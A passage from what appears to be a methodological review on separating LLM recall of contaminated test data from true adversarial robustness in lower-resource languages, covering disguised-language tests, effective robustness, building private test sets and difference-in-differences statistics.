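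Translated tests are not always misleading. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) tested 29 LLMs in five Nordic and Baltic languages, controlling for general model strength. Whether translated MMLU supported the same conclusions as native tests depended on how much the two overlapped in content and local knowledge. None of these studies attacked the texts, so the effect of translationese on robustness remains unmeasured.

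### Disguising the language

Another way to limit exposure is to change a language's written form so the model cannot recognise it. In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives some words or sentences with translations, and the solver works out the rules and uses them to translate new examples. The researchers replaced letters consistently throughout each puzzle and its answers.

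The letter replacements had to preserve each puzzle's logic. For example, the Turkish suffix for "without" is -siz, -suz, -süz or -sız, depending on the last vowel before it. Random swaps would break that rule, so specialists listed the permitted swaps for each puzzle.

The best score was about 0.59 on the original puzzles and 0.48 on the respelt ones. The losses were generally larger in widely spoken languages, with average drops of 0.59 on a Japanese puzzle and 0.57 on an Italian one. In the two hardest groups of puzzles, the link between number of speakers and size of loss was statistically significant. Number of speakers is a rough measure of available text, though, since Finnish has only a few million speakers, yet one of its puzzles had a drop of 0.59.

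This resembles the disputed pattern of smaller losses in lower-resource languages, but here the reason is that models had more knowledge of Japanese and Italian to lose, not that they were more resilient in the other languages. Khouja and colleagues also tested five new puzzles before they were published online, and respelling them caused a similar drop, so recall of published answers cannot explain the whole effect. Knowledge of the languages is one remaining explanation.

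Respelling also alters nearly every word, much as a typing error would, so the tokeniser splits the text into more and rarer pieces. This makes the input less useful to the model, in addition to removing the benefit of having seen the words in pretraining. The side effect should be strongest in well-resourced languages, whose words are normally split into fewer pieces.

The researchers tested for this with Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model. They either put dashes between the letters of the puzzle language or made every character a separate token:

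| Puzzles | Standard tokens | Dashes between letters | One token per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.053 |
| Respelt | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.035 |

Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokenisation is probably not the main problem, because neither change improved the score. But the table also shows that breaking up the tokens of the original puzzles lowered the score about as much as respelling them did. When both versions had their words broken up in the same way, the gap between them shrank from 0.037 to 0.006 or 0.018. Tokenisation could therefore account for half or more of this model's loss, although the estimate is rough because the scores are so low.

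Testing people can help measure how much harder the new spelling itself makes the puzzles. The researchers gave six easier puzzles to 172 English speakers, who scored 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the respelt versions. On the same puzzles, the models' score fell from 27.8% to 15.0%. The participants had never known the languages, so prior knowledge cannot explain their 5.7-point drop. This suggests that unfamiliar spelling accounts for part of the models' 12.8-point drop.

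Text classification needs a further change, because a respelt review contains no translations to learn from. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced whole tokens with others of similar frequency, which leaves tokenisation intact. The reversible version always uses the same replacement for a given token, such as "apple" for every "school". In the irreversible version, the replacement changes each time, so the model cannot decode the text. With 20 labelled examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B classified 72.3% of reversibly altered product reviews correctly and 64.7% of irreversibly altered ones. The gap was about the same for a 70-billion-parameter version and an instruction-tuned one.

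To apply this to robustness, a researcher would alter the English and L texts in the same way and attack both. If the advantage in L disappears, it depended on knowledge or recall of ordinary text, and repeating the test with new items can distinguish the two. If the advantage remains, neither is a likely cause. Fang and colleagues ran their experiments in English, where most common words are single tokens. In a language whose words take several tokens, the method would replace fragments independently and produce strings that resemble no language. Accuracy may also fall too close to chance for the attack to be informative.

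Using a real language that is almost absent from the web avoids these artificial changes. The original *LINGOLY* benchmark uses puzzles in more than 90 mostly low-resource languages and checks how many answers a model gets right without the information needed to solve them. In the later version of that check, GPT-4o got 2% of the respelt questions right and 8% of the original ones, partly because it already knew languages such as Welsh. A model that cannot read the language will perform at chance on classification. A glossary in the prompt would help, but a word edited by the attack would no longer match its entry, so the attack would test how well the model looks up misspelled words.

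### Robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts

In most of these designs, the conditions also differ in clean accuracy, which affects how much a model can lose. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, addressed this problem for classifiers of photographs. They found that accuracy on the standard test almost perfectly predicted accuracy on a newly collected one. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the harder test minus the accuracy predicted for it:

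ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the harder one, and β is the prediction. To obtain β, the researchers converted each accuracy x to its logit, ln(x / (1 − x)), and fitted a line to 78 models with no special robustness training.

For languages, acc₁ would be clean accuracy and acc₂ accuracy under attack, with a line fitted to many models in several languages. Suppose the line predicts that the attack lowers the logit by 1:

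| Language | Clean accuracy | Predicted under attack | Observed under attack | Absolute drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| L | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.15 | +0.09 |

The absolute drop is slightly larger in L, but the model's accuracy under attack there is 9 points higher than its clean accuracy predicts. A user should still consider the accuracy under attack, which is 55% in L and 77% in English. The fit should exclude points near chance, because floor effects would distort the line.

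Effective robustness does not correct for exposure. In the same example, suppose that English accuracy would be 0.80 without exposure and 0.60 under attack, exactly as the line predicts. Fragile recall raises clean accuracy to 0.90 but leaves accuracy under attack at 0.60. The line now predicts 0.77 under attack, so the model appears 17 points less robust than expected in English. L looks better by comparison, although the model's performance in L has not changed.

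Differences in training data also distort comparisons of robustness. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet with image models trained on YFCC. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the standard test was made from YFCC. A model tends to look robust when the standard test does not match its training data, because its low score on that test lowers the score predicted for it on the harder test.

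Their solution uses accuracy on both standard tests, x and y:

logit β(x, y) = a·logit(x) + b·logit(y) + c

The fit determines a, b and c. In another comparison, models trained on ImageNet appeared 3.9 points more robust than predicted on one shifted test when the prediction used one standard test, but only 0.6 points more robust when it used two.

A study of LLMs and encoders could use clean accuracy on two kinds of text in L, such as Bible verses and news, to predict accuracy under attack. The two kinds would match the text each model was pretrained on most. A second test made of new, unseen items would help reveal inflated scores on the public one. Fitting this relationship requires many models, which researchers can get by varying model size, training checkpoint and the amount of fine-tuning data. Shi and colleagues got theirs by training on parts and mixtures of their datasets.

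Bajpai and colleagues have since applied similar reasoning to languages. Across 20 LLMs and three benchmarks, accuracy in the source language, usually English, predicted accuracy in the other languages with an R² above 0.94. They also compared success rates question by question, asking each question ten times in each language. Their score is the slope m in

success rate in the other language = m × success rate in the source language.

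A robustness study could use unedited text as the source and edited text as the target, then compare m between languages. Bajpai and colleagues did not test attacks, and warn that contamination can inflate their score too.

The last table gives the result that would count against each explanation. The two final rows are adjustments to add to the five designs.

| Control | Result | Explanation it can rule out |
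|---|---|---|
| Exposed and unexposed items in L, matched | equal attack success rates, with enough items | recall of the test items in L |
| Reference model, on public and new items | the studied model's advantage is as large on new items | recall of the public test |
| Planted test items | no change in attack success, even with many copies | recall at the tested doses |
| Native and translated text in both directions | the advantage in L is as large on native text | translationese |
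| Disguised text, with tokenisation intact and accuracy above chance | the advantage in L remains | knowledge or recall of the ordinary written language |
| Several model sizes, with and without instruction tuning | the LLM's advantage remains at the encoder's size and without the tuning | size or instruction tuning |
| Effective robustness, on unseen items | accuracy under attack in L is above the prediction | a difference in clean accuracy |

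## Building a test set the model cannot have seen

Most ways of separating recall from resilience need test items that were not in the model's training data. Producing them takes seven steps: fixing the model version and its data cut-off (the date its training text ends), choosing a source, collecting or commissioning the text, labelling it, checking it, storing it and eventually retiring it. The cut-off comes first because no later step can correct an error in it.

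### Fixing the model and the date

Developers often state a knowledge cut-off, but a model's knowledge does not always end there. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, choosing questions whose answers were hard to predict. They then used an algorithm to look for dates after which a model's answers became clearly worse.

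| Model | Cut-off stated by the developer | Drops in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma-3-27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Asking a model for its training cut-off does not help. Grok-4 gave November 2023, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two drops, as in Claude Sonnet 4, may reflect a main round of training followed by a later one with less text.

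These drops show when a model's knowledge becomes sparse, but anyone building a test set needs to know the last date on which any text could have entered the training data. GPT-OSS-120B's stated cut-off is ten months after its drop, and a single test file from those months would be enough to expose the model to the test. The questions also came from English-language news, so the dates may not hold for text in other languages.

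For a model with downloadable weights, test text written after the release date is safe, because a downloaded copy does not change. A company can update a commercial model at any time, so researchers should request a dated version, record its name, switch off web search and collect the text as shortly before the test as they can. In a study of several models, the newest one determines the earliest safe date for the text.

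### Choosing a source

New text can come from four places, and each leaves some route into the training data.

| Source | Main attraction | How a model may still have met the text |
|---|---|---|
| Text published after the cut-off | cheap, and people wrote it for their own purposes | old text under a new date, quotations, later training |
| Unpublished archives | natural text by native speakers | a scan, another edition or a quotation online |
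| New writing by native speakers | control over topic, length and label | writers who copy, paraphrase or use an LLM |
| New translations | the same content in both languages | a source text that the model already knows |

A recent date on a web page does not show when someone wrote the text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) took monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages and checked which month's versions each model predicted best. The RedPajama models' training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the models best predicted versions from 2019. One reason is that new web crawls collect many old copies of pages. The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's own site from its training data, but the data still contained Wikipedia text from other sites.

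An archive carries a similar risk, because its owner may not know about every copy. Newly written text can also include material the model may have seen, such as a proverb, a Bible verse or a half-remembered news story. Bloomz recalled memorised translations even from reworded sentences, so a new Kyrgyz translation of an old English test item may still trigger recall. Translators should therefore work only from new texts.

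Commissioning new texts leaves the fewest ways for test items to have entered the pretraining data, but people who write to order may produce blander text than usual. A sensible plan is to commission most of the set and take a smaller part from texts published after the model's training cut-off. If the model performs about equally well on both parts, the commissioned style is probably not distorting the result.

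### The West Frisian study

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (Hao, Amooie and colleagues, May 2026) is the best example to follow. It tests whether LLMs can correct mistakes in a speech recogniser's transcripts of West Frisian, a language with about 400,000 speakers in the north of the Netherlands. The public test set was the Frisian part of Common Voice, a collection of recordings of sentences taken mainly from public sources such as Wikipedia.

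Hao and colleagues distrusted the public data because languages like Frisian have little text online, and much of it comes from a few widely reused sources. An LLM's pretraining data may well include those sources. They also doubted that a contamination test could determine whether it did, since some commercial models have filters that stop them from reproducing their training text.

They therefore built a second test from 103 sentences in a Frisian storybook and 100 sentences that a native speaker wrote for the study. They checked that the storybook was not available online in electronic form. Four native speakers, all men, read the sentences aloud in a sound laboratory, which produced 811 recordings. The public test had 3,171 recordings by 904 speakers.

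A recogniser fine-tuned on other Common Voice recordings produced its five best guesses for each recording in both tests. GPT-5.1 and two smaller LLMs then each wrote a corrected sentence from these guesses, with up to ten worked examples in the prompt. For comparison, the researchers combined the recogniser with a trigram model, a simple statistical model of three-word sequences, trained only on Common Voice text. The table gives word error rates, the number of wrong, missing and extra words per 100 words of the correct text.

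| | Public test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 13.5 | 21.1 |
| Best of its five guesses, chosen with the answer known | 9.6 | 18.0 |
| Recogniser with trigram model | 12.1 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.1, best setting | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Share of errors removed by the trigram model | 10% | 9% |
| Share of errors removed by GPT-5.1 | 34% | 35% |

GPT-5.1 removed about a third of the recogniser's errors in both tests, and its individual corrections were about equally reliable, with 81% right on the public test and 84% on the new one. Its final error rate was 8.9% on the public test and 13.8% on the new one, but the new recordings were harder for the recogniser to begin with, so this difference does not by itself show that GPT-5.1 had memorised the public sentences. The smallest LLM, Qwen3-8B, changed almost nothing in either test, even after fine-tuning.

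Hao and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1's gains mainly reflect real skill. The new test supports this well, but it is weaker evidence that the public score is not inflated at all, because the two tests also differ in topic, speakers and recording conditions, and some kinds of error are easier to correct than others. The 811 recordings also cover only 203 different sentences. The researchers report one combined result for the storybook and the newly written sentences. Reporting them separately would have been an easy way to check whether the storybook had entered the training data through a scan that an online search would miss.

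Transcript correction is a different task from classification, and the experiment included no attacks on the texts, so a robustness study can copy the design but not use the numbers. The useful parts of the design are keeping the public test alongside the new one, running a simple reference model on both, and comparing changes from a shared starting point.

### Collecting, labelling and checking

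A comparison between English and a lower-resource language L needs new texts in both. If only the L texts were new, a difference between the languages could come from the age of the texts. To control for translationese, half the texts should be written originally in English and half in L, and each should be translated into the other language.

When the new set has to match a public one, the researcher can turn each old item into a specification for a new one. For a 22-word travel sentence in standard Kyrgyz, the researcher asks for a new travel sentence of 18 to 26 words in the same variety. Doing this for every item, or for a random sample, matches the new set to the old one on topic, length, label balance and dialect. Writers should see the specification and a few examples but not the old item, since they might paraphrase it. They should also agree not to use an LLM.

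At least three speakers then label each text without seeing the intended label or each other's answers. The researcher should mix in some items from the old benchmark, because its published agreement figures come from different annotators following different instructions. If the same annotators agree on 92% of the old items but only 80% of the new ones, the new set is more ambiguous. The researcher can remove doubtful items, provided the same rule applies to both sets. A commercial LLM should not do the labelling, because it would receive every item before the test began.

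The next step is to check for spelling mistakes, near-copies within the set and borrowed passages. It is best to search for borrowed passages in a downloaded web corpus, since typing private sentences into a search engine would send them to another company. Readers also need to check the attacked versions separately to confirm that the labels are still correct.

A consent form should tell contributors that their texts will stay private for some time, that companies' models may process them, and that the researcher will eventually publish them. It should also give a deadline for withdrawing. In a small language community, readers may recognise a writer from a story or a dialect word even after names are removed.

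Only 17 of the 51 multilingual benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues audited report annotator pay, although it is easy to report, and only 8 describe their annotators' backgrounds. Paying by the hour is safer than paying by the sentence, which rewards fast copying. The fee should also compensate contributors for being unable to publish their own texts until the test set is retired.

### When the new set is harder

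Even after careful matching, the new items can be harder than the old ones, and this can look like contamination. Clean accuracy falls on the new items, as it would if the model had memorised the old ones. The attack success rate may also rise, since harder items tend to be easier to attack. We would expect the same rise if recall had protected the old items from edits.

A reference model that has met neither set helps to separate the two. These are invented attack success rates in language L:

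| Model | Public items | New items | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM under study | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Reference model | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.11 |

The LLM's rate rises by 0.12 and the reference model's by 0.11, so exposure might explain only the remaining 0.01. Without the reference model, the first row would suggest that the LLM had been relying on recall. The subtraction assumes that extra difficulty affects both models equally, so it works best when they have similar clean accuracy.

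Fine-tuning the reference model on the old benchmark's training items can undermine this check. The model would then fit the old style, so its results would worsen too much on the new items, and the subtraction could hide real exposure in the LLM. Hao and colleagues suspect this kind of mismatch in their trigram model, which made 11.3% of the new Frisian sentences worse. Fine-tuning on equal amounts of old-style and new-style text would avoid the problem.

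### Performance before and after the cut-off

Researchers have long looked for contamination by comparing scores on older and newer data. In an early example, *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) tested 12 models on 16 English classification datasets. They counted training examples of the task as contamination, as well as leaked test items. The models beat a baseline that always gives the same answer more often on datasets released before the models' training text was collected than on later ones. Among 51 pairings of a model and a later dataset with no other sign of contamination, the model clearly beat this baseline in only one.

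Li and Flanigan checked whether newer datasets were harder and found no relation between a dataset's release year and the accuracy of a fine-tuned baseline (R² = 0.001). The survey *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) describes another study of OpenAI models with a similar result. However, the finding that LLMs barely work on new classification data is out of date. GPT-4o-mini, for example, did well on the newly built Polish safety test.

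More recent results are less consistent. For *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had an LLM write 1,643 multi-step questions from maths and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models scored on average 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after the models' training cut-offs. The researchers suggest one possible reason, that the later papers contained easier results.

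They then used some of the same papers to test whether models could fill in key terms missing from the abstracts. This time, the three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on papers published after their cut-offs. On abstracts from an earlier study, three other models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points. The drop after the cut-off can also vanish when an LLM rewords the questions, as happened with programming problems on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear drop.

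A model may therefore have been exposed even if there is no drop. Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers that OLMo 2, an open model, had been trained on, and estimated which of 10,000 training documents most influenced its answers to questions based on each paper. The source paper ranked as most influential for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the LLM-written ones.

In a robustness study, the old and new sets should both contain natural text that no LLM has rewritten. It also makes sense to compare the sets before and after the attack, since the attack's edits may prevent the model from recalling text it saw in pretraining.

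Averaging scores over several years can hide a sudden drop in performance. *InteractBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, reports no such drop for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but its curves show the average score on all problems from a given year onwards. Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems from each year between 2016 and 2023 and 50% of those from 2024 and 2025, with equally many problems each year. Its average is 74% from 2016 onwards, 70% from 2020, 65% from 2022, 60% from 2023 and 50% from 2024. This curve slopes down gradually, whereas separate scores for each year would show the 30-point drop between 2023 and 2024.

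*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compared scores by exam year and found no consistent decline in recent years. It used the English versions of the exams, so the result provides little evidence about exposure in Polish. None of these comparisons includes an attack or tests a lower-resource language, so their results cannot substitute for new data.

### Keeping the set private

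A test set can leak as soon as its makers start using it. In ChatGPT's first year, many researchers pasted test items into its website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on them. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 papers that had evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of them, the researchers had used the website, exposing about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. We don't know how much of this OpenAI trained on. Robustness tests, which use edited versions of test items, pose a particular problem because a filter that looks for the original items may miss the edited ones.

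Even a dataset released after a model's cut-off can leak in this way. Li and Flanigan found suspiciously high scores for later GPT-3 versions on FOMC, a financial dataset. Its creators had tested GPT-3 models on it before releasing it, and OpenAI may have used those inputs in later updates.

Companies' current API terms are stricter. OpenAI does not train on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. By default it keeps logs for up to 30 days, but it keeps uploaded files, batch jobs and hosted evaluations until the customer deletes them. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) let the company use inputs from unpaid accounts to improve its products, and human reviewers may read those inputs. Paid use is exempt, as is all use in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

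In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises approved customers that it will not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts to its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, for at least 30 days by default. Anthropic is offering eligible customers a temporary exception for internal business applications, but this may not cover a university's research.

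These terms make training on a private test unlikely, but researchers outside the company cannot verify that it follows them. Running open models on the researcher's own computers avoids this problem, so researchers should test those models first and commercial models last. An attack that searches for damaging edits should also run locally where possible. One such attack needed about 37 attempts per text in Hindi, so running it on 300 texts would leave about 11,000 near-copies in a company's logs. Researchers can expose far less by preparing the edits on a local model and sending the commercial model only each original and a few edited versions.

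The test files belong in encrypted storage, with the key kept separately and a record of who has had access. Accidental leaks commonly happen through shared online documents and public code repositories. If a test file has to be online, encrypting it stops web crawlers from collecting readable text.

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that the makers of a test add to its files. If a model later reproduces the string, its training data probably included a file containing it. Model developers can also search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it, but *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that this depends on their willingness to do so. *AgentFairBench* (2026) attaches a canary to every private test item and searches model outputs for exact matches and for near matches, in case a model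 reproduces the string with a small error.

The same canary is in *AgentFairBench*'s public repository, so a model that reproduces it may have seen only the public files. Using different strings for the public and private parts would show which one had leaked. The canary is also lost when a researcher copies only the text of an item into a prompt, so it does not protect against leaks through a company's logs.

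### Publishing and retiring the set

Other researchers need to be able to check a result, which is hard when the test is secret. Before the first test, the makers can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. They can later prove that they did not replace inconvenient items. With the results, they can publish:

- a random sample of perhaps 50 texts per language, with labels and edited versions
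- the instructions for writers and annotators, the attack program and the prompts
- a table with the length, topic, label and annotator agreement of every private item, and each model's answers before and after the attack

The table lets others recalculate every score without reading the texts. Reporting the scores on the public sample separately shows whether that sample is typical of the full test set. A second laboratory can hold an encrypted copy and repeat the test on its own computers, which also guards against errors in the original program.

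It helps to decide before the first test when a test set will be retired. Its makers should retire it if someone posts it online, if a company's terms allowed training on it, or if a later model reproduces its canary string. To detect less obvious leaks, they can divide the texts randomly into several parts and use only one at first. If a new model does much better on the used part than on an untouched one, the used part has probably leaked.

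When the test set is retired, its makers can publish everything, as the consent form promised. They should include the publication date, because models trained after it may have seen the set. The set remains valid for open models whose weights were released before anyone wrote the texts, so other researchers can repeat the original test on those models years later.

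## Analysing the results: a worked example

Suppose a researcher has attacked an LLM and a reference model on a public test set and a new one, in English and in a lower-resource language L. In this invented study, each figure is an attack success rate over 300 texts that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Model | Test set | English | L | Advantage in L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | public | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
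| LLM | new | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Reference model | public | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| Reference model | new | 0.56 | 0.61 | −0.05 |

On the public set, the LLM looks 12 points more robust in L than in English. On the new set, the advantage is 1 point. The amount that disappeared is a difference in differences:

(0.40 − 0.28) − (0.42 − 0.41) = 0.11.

This subtraction removes anything that weakens the attack in L by the same amount on both sets, such as a poor synonym list. It does not remove a change in difficulty between the sets that affects only one language, which is why the researcher needs the reference model. That model's advantage was −0.05 on both sets, so its difference in differences is zero and the adjusted figure for the LLM remains 0.11.

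The separate rates help to locate the cause. From the public set to the new set, the LLM's rate rose by 2 points in English and 13 in L, while the reference model's rose by 1 point in each. This suggests that the LLM's recall in L survived the edits. If its recall in English had been fragile, its English rate would have fallen on the new set.

### How uncertain the 11 points are

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test items as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible items. The standard error then describes how much a result would vary if the researcher had drawn other items. For a rate p measured on n items it is √[p(1 − p) / n], and for a sum or difference of independent rates the squared errors add up:

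SE = √[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.28 × 0.72 + 0.42 × 0.58 + 0.41 × 0.59) / 300] ≈ 0.056.

The 95% interval is 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.056, or roughly 0.00 to 0.22. Subtracting the reference model's change adds four more uncertain rates, which raises the standard error to 0.080 and widens the interval to −0.05 to 0.27, which includes zero. The reference model's apparent lack of change is uncertain by 11 points in either direction, as much as the effect under study.

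Analysing the two test sets separately makes this easy to miss. The LLM's advantage in L has an interval of 0.04 to 0.20 on the public set and −0.07 to 0.09 on the new one, so only the public advantage is statistically significant. This difference in significance does not establish that the two advantages differ. The second interval also does not show that the LLM is equally robust in both languages, since it is compatible with a real advantage of up to 9 points in L.

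The result is firmer when the comparison is limited to L, where the LLM's recall rose by 12 points more than the reference model's, with an interval of 1 to 23 points. A researcher could report this as the main result only if they had named recall in L as the hypothesis before collecting any data, because picking the most favourable of several comparisons after seeing the table makes a spurious finding more likely.

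### How many items the study needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect δ at the usual 5% level, a study needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

attacked items per cell, where V is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the rates in the comparison. Here V is 1.90 for the eight rates and δ is 0.11, so n is about 1,230. With 300 items, the chance of detection was only 28%. With 1,200, the standard error would be 0.040 and the interval for the same result 0.03 to 0.19.

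Only texts that the model classifies correctly count towards this number. At a clean accuracy of 80%, 1,200 attacked items require 1,500 texts per language in each set, so the researcher would have to commission 3,000 new texts. The size of the public set may be a tighter limit, since SIB-200 has only 1,004 items per language, including those meant for training. If the public set yields only 300 attacked items, the standard error of the adjusted result stays above 0.055 however many new texts the researcher adds.

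### What changes when items are paired

The calculation so far treats all the cells as independent, but both models usually classify the same texts, and a text that is easy to attack tends to fool both. Part of the sampling error then cancels when the researcher subtracts one model's rate from the other's:

SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' results on the same items. With r = 0.5 in every cell, the standard error of the adjusted result falls from 0.080 to 0.056, and about 600 items per cell are as informative as 1,200 independent ones. (Miller's worked example puts the saving in variance at a third for this correlation, but his formula gives a half.)

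Translations of the same text are also paired. Pairing makes the estimated difference between languages more precise and the average over languages less precise. The maths test MGSM, for example, contains the same 250 problems in each of ten languages. When Miller treated its 2,500 items as independent, the standard error of a model's average score was 0.86 points. Allowing for the shared problems raised it to 1.62.

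A bootstrap accounts for every kind of pairing at once. The researcher draws items at random with replacement, keeps all the translations and model results for each item together, and recalculates the adjusted figure. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated figures forms the interval. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, used 10,000 resamples in an experiment on exposure.

Attacking the same text several times with different random seeds adds answers but no new items. According to the documentation of *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing language models, treating repeated samples as independent understates the error. A bootstrap over items does not capture variation between training runs. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned each of four models four times on leaked test items. The gain in accuracy on those items differed by 8 to 9 points between runs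 of the same model. A fine-tuned reference model therefore needs several training runs.

### What the calculation assumes

The main assumption is that the LLM's advantage in L would have changed between the two sets by the same amount as the reference model's if there had been no exposure. Economists call this kind of condition parallel trends, and *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) states it formally for language models. The new set can be harder than the public one, and the difference in difficulty can be larger in L, as long as this affects both models equally.

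Subtracting one model's change in score from another's may fail when the models are very different. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) gave models exam questions in their original languages and in English translation. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 79.7% on the originals and 71.2% on the translations, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.7% and 47.0%. Translation lowered Gemini's score and raised Llama's, so the subtraction would have increased the error.

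A researcher can work out how large a mismatch would overturn the conclusion. Opoku and Banahene widen the interval on each side by ρ, the largest mismatch they allow. With 1,200 items per cell, the interval of 0.03 to 0.19 becomes 0.01 to 0.21 for ρ = 0.02 and −0.02 to 0.24 for ρ = 0.05. The conclusion therefore holds for a mismatch of up to about 3 points. In one of their simulations, the true mismatch was 5 points, and intervals calculated without allowing for it contained the right answer 44.5% of the time instead of 95%.

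The new items must also be unexposed, so they cannot be reworded versions of the old ones. In the fine-tuning experiments, training on leaked maths problems raised accuracy by an average of 25 points on the leaked wording and 19 points on paraphrases that the models had never seen. Comparing the originals with the paraphrases would therefore have revealed only 6 points of the 25-point gain.

The difference in differences requires only that any gap in attack strength between English and L be the same on both sets. Longer new texts in L, for example, could violate this assumption by raising the rate there on their own. But to conclude from the new set that the LLM is about equally robust in both languages, the researcher needs attacks that impair readers equally in English and L.

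Finally, clean accuracy must be well above the constant-answer baseline in all eight cells.

### Different items for different models

Attack success rate counts only the texts that a model classified correctly before the attack, so models with different clean accuracy are scored on different sets of texts. Suppose an LLM and an encoder both classify the same 300 texts. The encoder gets 180 right, and the LLM gets those 180 and another 90 harder ones right. The attack overturns 36 of each model's answers on the shared 180 texts and 45 of the LLM's answers on the other 90. The LLM's attack success rate is 81/270 = 0.30 and the encoder's is 36/180 = 0.20, although they are equally robust on the texts that both classified correctly.

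The researcher should therefore repeat the analysis on items that every model classifies correctly, in both languages if the texts are parallel. The pairing formula above also applies only to these shared items. They are easier than the full test, and there are fewer of them with each added model. If each model is 80% accurate and their errors are unrelated, two models will both classify 64% of the texts correctly, and five models will all classify 33% correctly. It makes sense to drop models near the baseline first, since a single weak one can remove most of the test.

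Exposure can still affect which items remain, because recall lets the LLM correctly classify hard items it would otherwise have missed. Accuracy under attack, calculated over all the texts, avoids this selection, but exposure can raise it simply by raising clean accuracy. If both analyses lead to the same conclusion, differences in the attacked items probably do not explain the result.

In Lent's study, the number of attacked texts varied widely between models and languages. Lent argues that more than 3,000 classifiers give the study strong statistical power despite the small number of texts. But for a question about resource level, the number of languages matters more than the number of classifiers, because the classifiers for a language share the same texts and retraining one with another seed adds no languages.

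### Many languages

With more than two languages, a mixed-effects logistic model can replace the hand calculation. Let p be the probability that the attack overturns a correct answer. The model is

log[p / (1 − p)] = fixed effects + u(model) + v(language) + w(item) + z(model, language).

The fixed effects are the variables of interest: whether the item is new, whether the model is the LLM or a reference model, how much text the language has, and the products of these variables. The coefficient on the product of all three corresponds to the adjusted difference in differences. It measures whether the LLM's change between the sets, beyond that of the reference models, depends on how much text a language has.

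The other terms are random effects, which let some models, languages, items and model-language pairs have higher rates than the fixed effects predict. The change between the public and the new set must also vary randomly across languages and model-language pairs. Otherwise, the analysis treats every item as separate evidence about resource level, and the interval becomes far too narrow.

Leaving out the item term wastes information. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. With a random effect for subject only, the standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding a random effect for each question lowered it to 0.0130. He also warns that the software sometimes estimates the variation between groups as zero and then ignores the grouping without reporting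 it, so the researcher should check the estimates.

The logistic model measures changes in log-odds, and equal changes in percentage points can differ greatly in size on that scale. A rise from 0.05 to 0.10 more than doubles the odds, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 increases them by 22%. The choice of scale does not change the conclusion in the invented study, because all the rates are between 0.28 and 0.61.

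*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model of this kind to maths problems in 15 languages. Accuracy was 3.1 points lower on problems with new names and numbers than on the originals from the public test GSM8K. The loss ranged from 1.7 points in English to 5.5 in Russian and had no detectable relation to how much text is available in a language. If the language models had relied on memorised English wording, accuracy should have fallen most in English. *MGSM-Pro* found larger losses in low-resource languages, but it measured them relative to the starting score, and 3 points is a larger share of 30 than of 90.

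### Why ten languages are too few

Resource level is a property of a language, so ten languages provide only ten data points about it. Suppose five languages have a lot of text and five have little, and true attack success rates vary within each group with a standard deviation of 0.08, which is within the range Lent found for XLM-R large on SIB-200. With n attacked items per language, the standard error of the gap between the groups is about √[(0.08² + 0.24/n) × (1/5 + 1/5)].

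| Languages | Attacked items per language | Standard error of the gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
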